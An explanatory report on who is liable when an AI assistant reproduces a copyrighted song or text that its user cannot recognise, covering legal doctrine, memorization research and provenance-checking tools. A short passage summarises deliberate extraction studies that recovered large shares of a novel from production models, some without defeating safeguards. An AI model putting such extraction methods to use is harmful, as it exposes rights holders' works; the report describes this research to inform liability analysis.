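# Who answers when an AI assistant copies and its user cannot tell

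## The parties, the legal terms and one example

Generative AI systems produce text, music, pictures and computer code. Sometimes the result closely follows a work that someone else owns, and the person who asked for it often cannot tell. Courts applying copyright law, which gives authors control over the copying of their works, then have to decide who answers to the owner: the company that trained the system, the company that offers it, or the person who used the result. Rights holders have brought such cases in the United States, Germany and Canada. The same difficulty arises outside copyright whenever an assistant does harm that its user could not foresee.

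Suppose that a café owner wants music for an advertisement. She asks an AI assistant for an original tune and mentions no song and no singer. The assistant returns a tune that closely follows a song still under copyright. She has never heard the song. She likes the tune, sets the advertisement to it and publishes it, and the song's owner sues. Three variants each change one fact:

- Variant A: she named the singer in her instruction.
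- Variant B: the assistant fetched the song from the web while answering, instead of reproducing it from its weights, the numbers that a model retains from training.
- Variant C: an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with little or no review of each step, composed the tune and published it without her hearing it.

The café example is realistic. According to a complaint described in Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026), Lyria 3, a music generator available within Google's Gemini assistant, was released on February 18, 2026. *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Goodyear, 2024) uses a similar example, in which a student asks an assistant for the words of a love song, sets them to music and posts a recording, unaware that the words resemble a Taylor Swift hit. A lawsuit filed on December 4, 2026 resembles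 Variant A. According to *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026), an electronic artist from Iowa who performs as Zanther asked the music generator Udio for a song in his own style. He alleges that about 30 seconds of the result substantially reproduce one of his choruses. This is so far only an allegation, and he sued Udio's maker, not a user. But advertisers also get sued over music, with or without AI. Law360's *Sony Sues Kroger Over Influencer Ads With Copyrighted Music* reports a suit against an American grocery chain over the sound in promotional videos.

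### Who the parties are and what each can see

The developer trains the model. The provider, often the same company, offers it to users as a service. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or work. If the café owner in the example used an advertising app that contained someone else's model, the app's maker would be a deployer. The user gives the instruction and receives the output. The rights holder owns the copyright in the song, and may be the songwriter, a publisher or a collecting society that manages the rights of many songwriters.

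| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, and its own choices about what to filter | Why the model produced this tune for this instruction |
| Provider | The instruction, the output and any web page the assistant fetched | What the café owner later does with the tune |
| Deployer | The requests and outputs that pass through its product | The training data |
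| User | Her instruction and the tune (in variant C, only the instruction) | The training data, and any likeness to songs she does not know |
| Rights holder | The published advertisement | The instruction, the training data, or even that an assistant was involved |

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain of eight stages. People create works, someone converts them into digital data, and someone compiles the data into a training dataset. A developer trains a base model on the dataset, and the same developer or another company may fine-tune the model for a particular purpose. A company deploys it as a service, and users generate outputs. Developers also keep adjusting the system before and after release, which is called alignment. Generation is the only stage that most users see directly. Choices at every other stage can make copying more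 or less likely, and the café owner made none of them.

A company can have the training data and still be unable to explain why its model produced a particular tune. Goodyear stresses that neither developers nor users can precisely predict or explain a given output. There is separate technical evidence on how a model comes to store a song in its weights.

How much the rights holder can see depends partly on how the developer released the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish open models, whose developers publish both the weights and information about the training data, from semi-closed models, where they publish only the weights, and closed models, where they publish neither. With an open model, the rights holder may be able to look up whether the song was in the training data. With a closed one, they have to infer it from outputs, as the German collecting society GEMA did in its case against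 Suno, an American provider of a music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and submitted the outputs that resembled the songs to the court. The court inferred from the complexity and length of the matches that the model had memorized the songs. Its judgment of July 31, 2026 is not final. GEMA's prompts also contained each song's title and lyrics, so they were much more specific than the café owner's request.

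*Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity*, from the Canadian collecting society SOCAN, presents a lawsuit that lists 150 Suno outputs. SOCAN did not need to prompt Suno to get them, because anyone can search for them on Suno's platform.

### What the owner of the song must prove

Most of the definitions here come from US law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has model jury instructions on what each side must prove. Its *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying* requires the song's owner to show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the song. Copyright does not protect a stock chord sequence that the songwriter took from common use, because it is not original.

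The Ninth Circuit observed in *Three Boys v. Bolton* (2000) that proof of copying is often circumstantial, particularly in music. Its jury instruction *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* gives the owner two ways to prove copying indirectly. The owner usually shows that the alleged copier had access to the song and that the two works are substantially similar, meaning alike enough in protected expression for copyright law to treat the likeness as copying. The court's instructions divide that comparison into an extrinsic test, which objectively compares particular elements such as melody and rhythm, and an intrinsic test of how alike the works seem to an ordinary listener. The owner does not need separate proof of access if the likeness is "striking", meaning so close that coincidence or a shared older source cannot plausibly explain it. A jury may then infer copying from the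 likeness alone.

Either route creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut by proving independent creation. A songwriter who writes the same melody as an earlier song without drawing on it has not infringed.

Access means a reasonable opportunity to hear or copy the song before the later work was created. The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* requires more than a bare possibility. The owner can trace a chain of events from the song to the defendant, or show wide circulation through the song's commercial success in the relevant market. The song's presence on a website does not by itself establish wide circulation.

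The café owner never heard the song, which would normally suggest independent creation, but she did not create the tune. Under the instruction's alternative wording for such cases, what matters is whether "whoever created the work owned by the defendant" had access to the song. That wording fits a café that bought a jingle from a composer. It fits an assistant less well, because someone must first decide who or what "created" the tune, and whether a song's presence in the training data counts as an opportunity to hear or copy it. In variant A, the café owner knew of the singer, so the song's owner can argue that she had a reasonable opportunity to hear the song herself. In variant B, if the provider kept a record of the fetched page, the song's owner could use it to show the chain of events with little further evidence.

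### Direct and secondary liability, strict liability and fault

Direct infringement means committing the infringing act oneself. Under the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, anyone who violates one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer. These include the rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies and perform it in public. The Ninth Circuit notes that "copying" is shorthand for infringing any of them. The café example therefore contains at least two acts that could infringe, making the tune and publishing it, and different parties may have committed them. For each act, the owner must show that the defendant caused the infringement, which can be the hardest part of the case when a machine does the copying.

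Secondary liability is legal responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed. US copyright law has two forms of it, and both require a direct infringer.

Contributory liability requires intent. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.20 Secondary Liability—Vicarious Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof*, vicarious liability depends on whether the defendant received a direct financial benefit from the infringement and had the right and ability to supervise or control it.

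Liability rules also differ in whether they require fault. A fault rule makes a person liable only for harm done intentionally or carelessly, while strict liability can apply without intent or carelessness. Liability for direct copyright infringement is strict. Groh points out in *Contribution and Indemnification Among Multiple Infringers* that a person can be liable without fault or even knowledge. In *Williams v. Gaye*, a dispute over the Marvin Gaye song "Got To Give It Up", the Ninth Circuit approved a jury instruction that infringement does not require knowledge. If the café owner infringed directly, she is liable even if she acted in good faith, though her good faith may reduce the damages.

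Contributory liability requires intent, but a defendant can be vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement. The distinction between direct and secondary liability is therefore not the same as the distinction between strict and fault-based liability.

### Who is liable, who finally pays and who deserves blame

In everyday talk about "responsibility", people mix up three questions. The first is who is liable to the victim, meaning that the song's owner can get a judgment against them. The second is who ends up paying once the defendants have settled accounts among themselves. The third is who deserves blame, which is a moral question even where legal rules take blame into account.

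When several defendants are liable for the same loss, their liability is often joint and several. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017) that each defendant who jointly caused the harm is liable for the entire amount, but the plaintiff recovers that amount only once. Suppose a court finds the café owner and the provider jointly liable and awards the song's owner $30,000. That is the most the copyright statute allows for one work when the infringement was not wilful and the song's owner chooses a fixed award over proving actual loss. The song's owner may collect all of it from the provider, all of it from the café owner, or some from each. For profits, *right of contribution for infringement* (Patry, 2006) notes that each infringer is separately liable for its own.

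Joint and several liability applies only to defendants who are already liable. The Law Commission of Ontario points out in its report on the subject that a plaintiff must prove the case against each defendant before any fault is divided among them. The Commission also gives a practical reason for the rule: defendants usually know better than the victim who else contributed, and a defendant liable for the full damages has a motive to bring the others into the case. The café owner knows which assistant she used, but the song's owner, who has only the advertisement to go on, may not.

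In many areas of law, a defendant who has paid the full damages can demand a share from the others who are liable, a right called contribution. But Patry reports that the US copyright statute provides no such right and that courts have uniformly refused to find one in federal law. In *Lehman Brothers, Inc. v. Wu* (2003), a federal court in New York declined to create one, reasoning that Congress had already legislated in great detail about liability and damages. Some courts have also held that state law cannot provide the right either, a conclusion that Patry questions. Where contribution is unavailable, the victim's choice of whom to collect from may determine who bears the cost.

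Indemnity shifts the whole loss from one party to another, while contribution divides it between them. IRMI's *indemnity* defines the contractual form, in which one party agrees to pay for losses that another may suffer. A court can also order indemnity without any such promise, as in the Eleventh Circuit case *Foley v. Luster* (2001). High-level distributors for Amway, a direct-selling company, used promotional videos by a videographer named Luster, who had put copyrighted songs in them without permission. Record companies sued the distributors and Luster, and everyone settled. Some distributors then tried to recover their share of the settlement and their legal fees from Luster under Florida law. They had to show that they were without fault, that their liability arose solely from Luster's acts, and that Luster alone was at fault. The jury found for three of the five sets of claimants,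 and the appeals court let the verdict stand.

Those three had paid the victims, had done nothing wrong and did not bear the cost in the end. The café owner's position is clearly similar, but it also differs from theirs. Florida's rule required the distributors' liability to be entirely vicarious and did not allow one side's fault to be weighed against the other's. The café owner published the tune herself, which may make her a direct infringer, and her supplier is a company running a machine rather than a person who chose a song.

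A party can also be blamed without being liable. After *Cox*, merely knowing that customers will use its service to infringe does not make a provider contributorily liable, according to the Ninth Circuit's *17.21 Secondary Liability—Contributory Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof*. Someone might still think badly of a provider that knew and did nothing.

### Copying and the comparison cases

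Copying is the main case because liability is strict and the user has little chance of noticing the problem. False statements and physical or psychological harm are useful comparisons. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the café owner that a rival failed a hygiene inspection, and she repeats this in her advertisement, damaging the rival's trade. She knows what claim she is making and can check it with the inspectors, whereas a tune contains no claim to check. American courts also usually require some degree of fault before holding a speaker liable for a false statement.

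Bad advice about storing food might cause physical harm, and long conversations that deepen a user's distress might cause psychological harm. The victim in such cases may be the user. The dispute is then about what the developer, provider or deployer owes her, rather than what she owes a stranger, and whether her own carelessness should reduce what she is owed.

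## How a model copies without showing its source

An assistant's model may reproduce a protected song from its weights, or the system around the model may fetch the song from the web and work from it, as in variant B. The provider can log a fetched page, but it has no comparable record when the song comes from the weights. Most of the research concerns text, where copying is easiest to measure, so its figures apply only partly to music.

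### From training text to weights and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer's software takes a stretch of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that the finished weights do not hold documents the way a database does. They encode statistical relationships, and even the people who build a model typically do not know which texts it has retained or where. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of the copyright cases that the article discusses. Cooper is a computer scientist.)

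To produce an answer, a model computes how probable each next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Usually several continuations are plausible. After "The dog barked at the", a model may rate "cat" as more probable than "moon" without either being close to certain. A model has memorized a passage when its training has made that passage far more probable than the alternatives. The model still picks each token by probability, but it almost always produces the same sequence. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a weighted die that lands on 3 in 95% of rolls.

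The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences at each step matter a great deal. Take a passage of 50 tokens:

- If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance of the full passage is less than one in a quadrillion.
- At 0.9 per token, it is about 1 in 200.
- At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%.

A model memorizes some works in its training data much more than others. In an experiment Lemley and Cooper describe, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, generated nearly all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model wrote a plausible story that mentioned the book's hero but did not reproduce its text. A model may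 therefore be unable to reproduce a song it was trained on. It may also have memorized a song that one prompt fails to draw out, since another prompt might succeed. Whether weights that encode a song are legally a copy of it is a separate question.

### Why duplicated works are the likeliest to return

Each time a passage appears in the training data, training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce it. A passage that appears once gets one small adjustment, which training on the rest of the data can easily outweigh. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in the field, and adds that larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions to do so.

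Memorization also rises more than proportionally with duplication. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models seldom memorize passages that are rarely duplicated, and models trained on the original data produced about ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with duplicates removed. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of what happens during training, concludes that most sequences leave no detectable trace in large models. It also warns that when a model appears to have memorized a text after a single exposure, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern.

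Image models behave similarly. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), researchers trained a small image generator on a standard collection of pictures in which they had repeated 64 images between 2 and 800 times each. Of 50,000 pictures the model then generated, 16,605 (about a third) were copies of one of those 64 images.

If melodies follow the same pattern, the café owner's tune is more likely to come from a hit with many recordings, covers and sheet music online than from an obscure song. That gives some protection, but only to users who know the hit. A song can be widely available online and still be unfamiliar to a particular user, perhaps because it was popular in another country or decade.

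Duplication is not the whole explanation, however, and some passages that occur only once in the training data do come back.

Developers can lower the risk by removing duplicates and choosing their data carefully, or by using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single work can influence the outputs. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data that met their rules on permitted use. Two independent audits found that only a negligible fraction of its responses were memorized. The model has 1.78 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and its small size may partly explain this result.

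A deployer can increase the risk of copying by fine-tuning a model. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a Llama 3.2 model before and after fine-tuning on a set of texts. The model reproduced almost none of their wording before fine-tuning, but afterwards nearly all its answers were exact or near-exact copies of the relevant passages. If the maker of an advertising app fine-tuned a music model on a catalogue of jingles and the app then returned one of them, the model's original developer might have had nothing to do with that copy.

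### What a fetched page leaves behind

With retrieval, the system runs a search or opens a web address, receives a document, and gives the model its text along with the user's instruction before the model writes. Each step is an ordinary software event, so the provider can store the address, the time and the text received, and can show the user a link. An agent's action log can hold the same information.

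A log establishes that the system fetched the page, and comparing the page with the output can show how much of the page appears there. The model may also have memorized the song, so this does not entirely rule out the weights as a source. But in variant B the song's owner can point to a specific document, and the café owner can check it before she publishes.

When the song comes from the weights, the system doesn't look anything up. It computes probabilities the same way it would for an original tune. A provider can save the instruction, the output and even the probability of each token without learning which training work the song came from. No record of the source is created, so the provider isn't hiding one. To find the source, someone has to compare the output with the training data.

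### When a match counts as memorization

Some overlap with earlier text is unavoidable because common phrases recur everywhere. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) says that a claim that a model has reproduced memorized text usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Cooper was responding to a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. That paper counted runs of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the passages sought. Cooper accepts that it also found genuine copying of hundreds of words in a row, but considers the headline percentages invalid. The dispute matters in practice because people suing or planning to sue AI companies had asked Cooper about citing the paper.

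Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some from entries written too late to be in it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for unseen passages as for seen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was predictable language.

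These thresholds are scientific rather than legal. A 50-token copy of a standard software license proves memorization but is unlikely to draw objections, while a short melodic phrase may be enough for a dispute over substantial similarity. Such counts also exclude paraphrases and altered melodies.

### How often ordinary requests lead to copying

Researchers often separate extraction, in which someone deliberately tries to get training text out of a model, from copying that nobody asked for. The café owner's case is the second kind, and Lemley and Cooper call the frequency of such copying "poorly understood". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares how models behave when someone is trying to extract text and when nobody is.

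The researchers used three models whose complete training data is public: Comma, a Danish-English model built on Comma, and the larger OLMo 3 32B. They gave each model 1,000 everyday sentences written by volunteers, 1,000 sentences from unseen sources that resembled its training data, and the first 50 tokens of 1,000 actual training documents. They removed any sentence from the first two groups that occurred in the training data. They generated ten continuations per prompt, each up to 256 tokens, and searched the whole training corpus for matches. They also had the models write with no prompt.

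Their strictest measure counts an output only if it is at least 50 tokens long and all of it appears in a training document. For both kinds of natural sentence, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs met this standard. For openings of training documents, 14 to 52 in 10,000 did. A looser measure, which may be closer to what a copyright owner would worry about, counts any output that contains a copied run of 50 tokens or more.

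| What the model received | Outputs with a copied run of 50+ tokens | Prompts with at least one such output in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% | Not applicable |

The last row is an exception to the general pattern. In three of the four pairings of model and training corpus, models copied about as much or more with no prompt as they did when given the opening of a training document. OLMo 3 produced a long copied run in 41.4% of its unprompted outputs. Most of this material was duplicated boilerplate such as licenses, code and templates, but duplication did not explain all of it. Even when only runs that occur once in the training data are counted, Comma copied in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, compared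 with 5.1% when it started from a training document.

These figures don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, for two main reasons. The study tested base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and Barmina and colleagues note that this training could raise or lower the rate. The prompts were also not a sample of real requests. The study did not test prompts that name a work or its author without quoting the work, so it does not cover Variant A, in which the café owner names the singer.

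*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did test chat assistants with realistic requests. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless prompts, such as requests for a travel post or a tutorial. Because most of these companies do not publish their training data, the researchers searched a 10-terabyte collection of web text instead. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the models' output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Rates in two collections of real conversations were similar.

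Fifty characters is only a short clause, and some of the matches were stock phrases. But two comparisons suggest that memorization also contributed. People writing on the same tasks copied less, apart from some plagiarized film reviews. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training data ended as for later ones.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, so a jingle may carry less risk than an explanatory text. Prompts that encouraged creativity lowered the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies. The café owner's request for an "original" tune may therefore have made copying less likely, but it could not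 rule it out.

Newer models may copy less on some tasks. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had several GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, write research papers from the title and abstract of an existing paper, then checked for shared runs of 8 and 13 words beyond those in the abstract. It found no sign that the models had reproduced papers from 2019 that were probably in their training data. The test covered only one kind of writing, and a specialist paper is likely to have far fewer copies online than a hit song.

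Deliberate extraction shows how much can be in the weights of a commercial model even if ordinary users rarely see it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four such models in August and September 2025. Their best runs recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word:

- 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet
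- 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 70.3% from Grok 3
- 4.0% from GPT-4.1

The researchers did not have to defeat any safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Most of their experiments on eleven books under copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, and they used different settings for each model, so the results do not rank the models. A café owner would not get a whole novel this way by accident. But the results make it hard for a provider to argue that its model could not have contained the work.

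### A small risk per user and a near certainty for the provider

Suppose each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a copy, a rate invented for this example. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one copy among *n* outputs is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 63% for 1,000 outputs and over 99.99% for 10,000. A provider whose service generates a million outputs should expect about 1,000 copies.

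The café owner, who asks for one tune, has a 0.1% risk of receiving a copy, which is small enough that she could reasonably ignore it in most business decisions. The provider faces the same rate across all its customers, so it can be practically sure that some of them will receive copies, although it cannot say in advance which ones.

The table above allows a rough test of the simplifying assumption of independence. If the ten outputs from each training-document opening had been independent and equally risky, copying rates of 9.0–13.6% would have produced at least one copy for about 61–77% of the openings. The actual figure was 21.1–35.9%, so copying was concentrated in certain prompts that repeatedly produced copies. For everyday sentences, the same calculation predicts about 4–9%, not far from the 3.3–7.2% that Barmina and colleagues observed.

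When copying is concentrated in particular passages and requests, the expected number of copies stays the same, but who can do something about them changes. A provider that sees the same passage appear in many users' outputs can investigate and block it. A user whose request happens to trigger a memorized song faces a much higher risk than average, and repeating the request may reproduce the song.

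### What a user can check

The most direct check is to search the training data for the output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's own open models (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It sorts the training text in advance, as a dictionary sorts words, so it can find any phrase quickly. It then finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive, and displays documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

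OLMoTrace needs the full training data, so an outsider cannot build an equivalent for a closed model. The provider could, if it has the data. Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. Several documents may contain the same phrase, and the model may have produced it some other way.

Exact matching also breaks down when the copy contains small changes. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a tool for code that tolerates them. Their model, SourceTracker, converts a code fragment into a list of numbers and picks the 100 most similar snippets in an index. A second program ranks those by the short character sequences they share with the fragment. The researchers scored the combination by how high it placed the true source, with 100% meaning always first. In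 an index of 100,000 snippets, and with some of the names in the code replaced at random, it scored:

- 10.5% for fragments of 7 tokens
- 68.9% for 30 tokens
- 89.6% for 60 tokens
- 99.3% for 480 tokens

On 60-token fragments with altered names, OLMoTrace's method scored only 44.3%, because every changed name interrupts the match. An exact-match search would presumably have similar trouble with a melody moved to a different key. SourceTracker was tested on fragments that the researchers had cut from snippets in the index, so the true source was always there to find. The source of real model output may not be in the index, and SourceTracker too depends on access to the training data.

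*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by searching the web. The tool, an add-on for a code editor, uses a model with web search to find pages related to a piece of generated code, compares the code on those pages with the generated code, and discards weak matches. With a strict threshold on cloned code, every link it displayed in two sets of tests was relevant. With a looser threshold on textual similarity, the share of relevant links in one set fell to 58%. The researchers could not measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody knows the full list.

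The tool also looks for the license under which others may reuse the code. In one set it found a license for 109 of 278 links and got six wrong. In the other it found 131 licenses and got 11 wrong. A match on the web is only evidence of similarity, because the code on the page might be AI-generated or copied from the same original the model copied.

Providers can check a model's output for copying before the user sees it. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) describes a filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that searches public code for the generated output and blocks it if it finds a match. The filter may let partial matches through. The need for it became clear in 2021, when a programmer got Copilot to reproduce a well-known routine from the game *Quake*, comments included. The game's license sets conditions on reuse, and a user who did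 not recognize the code could have broken them.

All these tools handle text or code, so the café owner could not run her tune through any of them.

### What developers must disclose about training data

Two laws require developers to publish some information about what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, providers describe their main datasets and types of source, and larger companies also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data includes copyrighted works.

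Neither law requires a list of individual works. The café owner might learn from a summary that the developer had collected material from a large music site, but not whether the song was there, whether the model memorized it, or whether her tune came from it. She also has no song to look up, because she does not know that her tune resembles one. The summaries are more useful to a rights holder who already suspects a particular developer, and to a deployer comparing models before building a product.

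### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

The easiest check is to ask the assistant where the tune came from. If the assistant retrieved the tune, its answer can be good, because the system can quote the address of the page it fetched and the provider can confirm it from its log. If the model memorized the tune, it has no record to consult. It generates an answer about its sources as it generated the tune, by producing probable text. It may name the right song because its training data contains descriptions of that song. It may just as easily name the wrong one or tell her that the tune is original.

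Bifolco and colleagues' 2025 tests are this report's most recent measurement of how a model responds when asked for links to the source of its code. The model could search the web, but in one set of tasks human reviewers judged only 14 of its 263 links highly relevant, or about 5%. In the other set, they judged 29 of 278 highly relevant, or about 10%. The second result overstates how well the model would usually do, because the researchers had chosen those tasks from an earlier study in which at least one relevant link had turned up. The reviewers were also judging whether a page contained closely related code, which is easier to establish than whether the model's code came from that page. Newer models may search better, but better search does not give a model a record of which training text shaped its output.

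Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may be able to read some of it. That reasoning is also generated text, and it can record a decision to write something cheerful in a major key without any trace of the song that made a particular sequence of notes so probable. If the reasoning names an existing song, the café owner can listen to it and compare, but if it names none, she has learned little about whether the tune is a copy.

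## Who made the copy, the user or the provider

Suppose the song's owner has shown that the café owner's tune copies the song. Liability for direct infringement is strict, so whoever made that copy is liable, careless or not. The song's owner could instead sue the provider for its customer's infringement, but *Cox* limited such claims in the United States. It therefore matters a great deal who made the copy. American courts look for the person whose conduct most directly caused the particular copy. A Munich court has looked at who controls the system that produced it, and an adviser to the EU's highest court has proposed a test that depends partly on the provider's precautions.

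### Making the tune and publishing it

These tests mainly concern who made the tune. Publishing it is a separate act, which the café owner does herself except in variant C. She picks the recording, edits it into her advertisement and puts the advertisement where the public can hear it. In editing, she also makes new copies of the audio, much as a customer at a photocopier does. A ruling that the provider made the tune would therefore give the song's owner another defendant but would not clear the café owner of what she did afterwards.

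European law also separates the two acts. Szkalej's *Copyright Liability and Generative AI* explains that an online infringement under EU rules requires either reproducing all or part of a work or communicating it to the public. If the café owner had listened to the tune once and deleted it, she would have communicated nothing to anyone, and her liability would depend entirely on whether making the tune was her act.

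Providers can also publish outputs. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a doctrinal analysis of the first generative AI copyright case before the EU's highest court, argues that distributing outputs, especially through public interfaces, may amount to communicating them to the public. Suno has such an interface, where anyone can search for outputs.

### Volitional conduct in US law

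Direct infringement in American law requires "volitional conduct", though the defendant need not have intended to infringe. Lee and colleagues explain that courts use this requirement to sort direct infringers from indirect ones, and that some courts reduce it to the question "who made this copy?" They describe the direct infringer as whoever "most proximately caused" the infringement by acting on a particular work or file. Many people contribute to any copy, including whoever built the copying machine, and "proximately" means that the court picks the one whose conduct was closest to the result.

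The requirement goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, which a federal court in California decided in 1995. A critic of the Church of Scientology had posted texts by its founder to an online discussion group. Netcom connected the critic's bulletin board to the internet, and its computers automatically copied every message and passed it on. The court declined to treat Netcom as a direct infringer. It accepted that copyright liability is strict, but reasoned that liability still requires some element of volition or causation, which is missing when someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

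The federal appeals court in New York took this further in 2008 in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, usually known as *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programs on hard drives at its own premises. A customer chose a program and pressed a button, and the company's equipment recorded it automatically. The court held that the customer made the recording, even though Cablevision had designed, housed and maintained the system. It distinguished a request to a human employee, who then operates a machine, from a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. It also observed that Cablevision chose which channels to carry but not which programs appeared on them. A company offering video on demand, by contrast, selects the individual titles.

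The standard comparison is with copy shops. As Lee and colleagues summarize the cases, a shop that makes photocopies for its customers is a direct infringer, but a shop that lets customers operate the photocopiers themselves is not. Similarly, an online service that offers a hand-picked selection of infringing files is a direct infringer, but one that lets users upload and download whatever they like is not.

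The Supreme Court has been less willing to treat the user as the only actor. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), it held that a company streaming broadcast television over the internet itself performed the programs, even though each subscriber chose what to watch and the equipment responded automatically. The majority relied on the service's close resemblance to cable television. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volition requirement.

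### Why a general instruction fits neither kind of copy shop

In the early cases, someone chose the work that was copied. The critic chose which texts to post, Cablevision's customer chose the program, and a customer at a photocopier brings the page. The café owner asked for an original tune and did not bring or choose an existing song. She is like Cablevision's customer only in that she gave a command to an automatic system.

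The provider is also not much like the copy shop's clerk, who sees the page and knows that the customer wants it reproduced. Nobody at the provider looked at the song or decided to copy it. Under *Cablevision*, a machine's automatic response to commands is a reason not to treat its owner as the copier. But Cablevision's machine recorded the program that the customer had selected. When the user gives only a general instruction, the computation inside the provider's system determines which of countless possible tunes comes out.

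If a court required conduct directed at this particular song, it might find that neither the user nor the provider was the direct infringer. Lee and colleagues think a court is unlikely to accept that result. Without a direct infringer there could be no secondary liability either, and generation would fall outside copyright law altogether.

A court would therefore have to stretch the test to treat either of them as the copier. The case for choosing the provider rests on decisions made before the café owner typed anything. The developer selected the training data, somewhat as a video-on-demand company selects its titles, and the provider decided to offer a model trained on it. The objection is that a developer collects works in bulk, often without anyone considering a particular song. Cablevision also chose its channels in bulk, and that was not enough to make it the copier.

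A court could instead find that the café owner made the copy, because the owner started the process and could have chosen not to. Both points are true, but this reasoning would make every user the maker of every output, however little the user's instruction had to do with it.

### From "heroic princesses" to a named character

Lee and colleagues propose that whether the user or the provider made the copy should depend on the facts, and they illustrate this with the Disney film *Frozen*.

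| Instruction | What the service returns | Likely direct infringer |
|---|---|---|
| "elsa and anna from frozen" | The two characters | The user, who asked for them |
| "heroic princesses" | The same two characters | The provider, whose service narrowed the possibilities to an infringing picture |
| "frozen 3 screenplay", given to a service that its maker fine-tuned to write sequels | A sequel based on the films | Both |

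The café owner's request resembles the "heroic princesses" case, in which Lee and colleagues compare the provider to a bookstore that stocks both legitimate and pirated editions. The store chose its stock, while the customer only asked for a book. Lee and colleagues call this argument "colorable", meaning plausible enough to deserve a hearing, but do not predict that it will win. The comparison also assumes that the model contained the copy before the user made the request, and courts disagree about whether a model contains a song in that sense.

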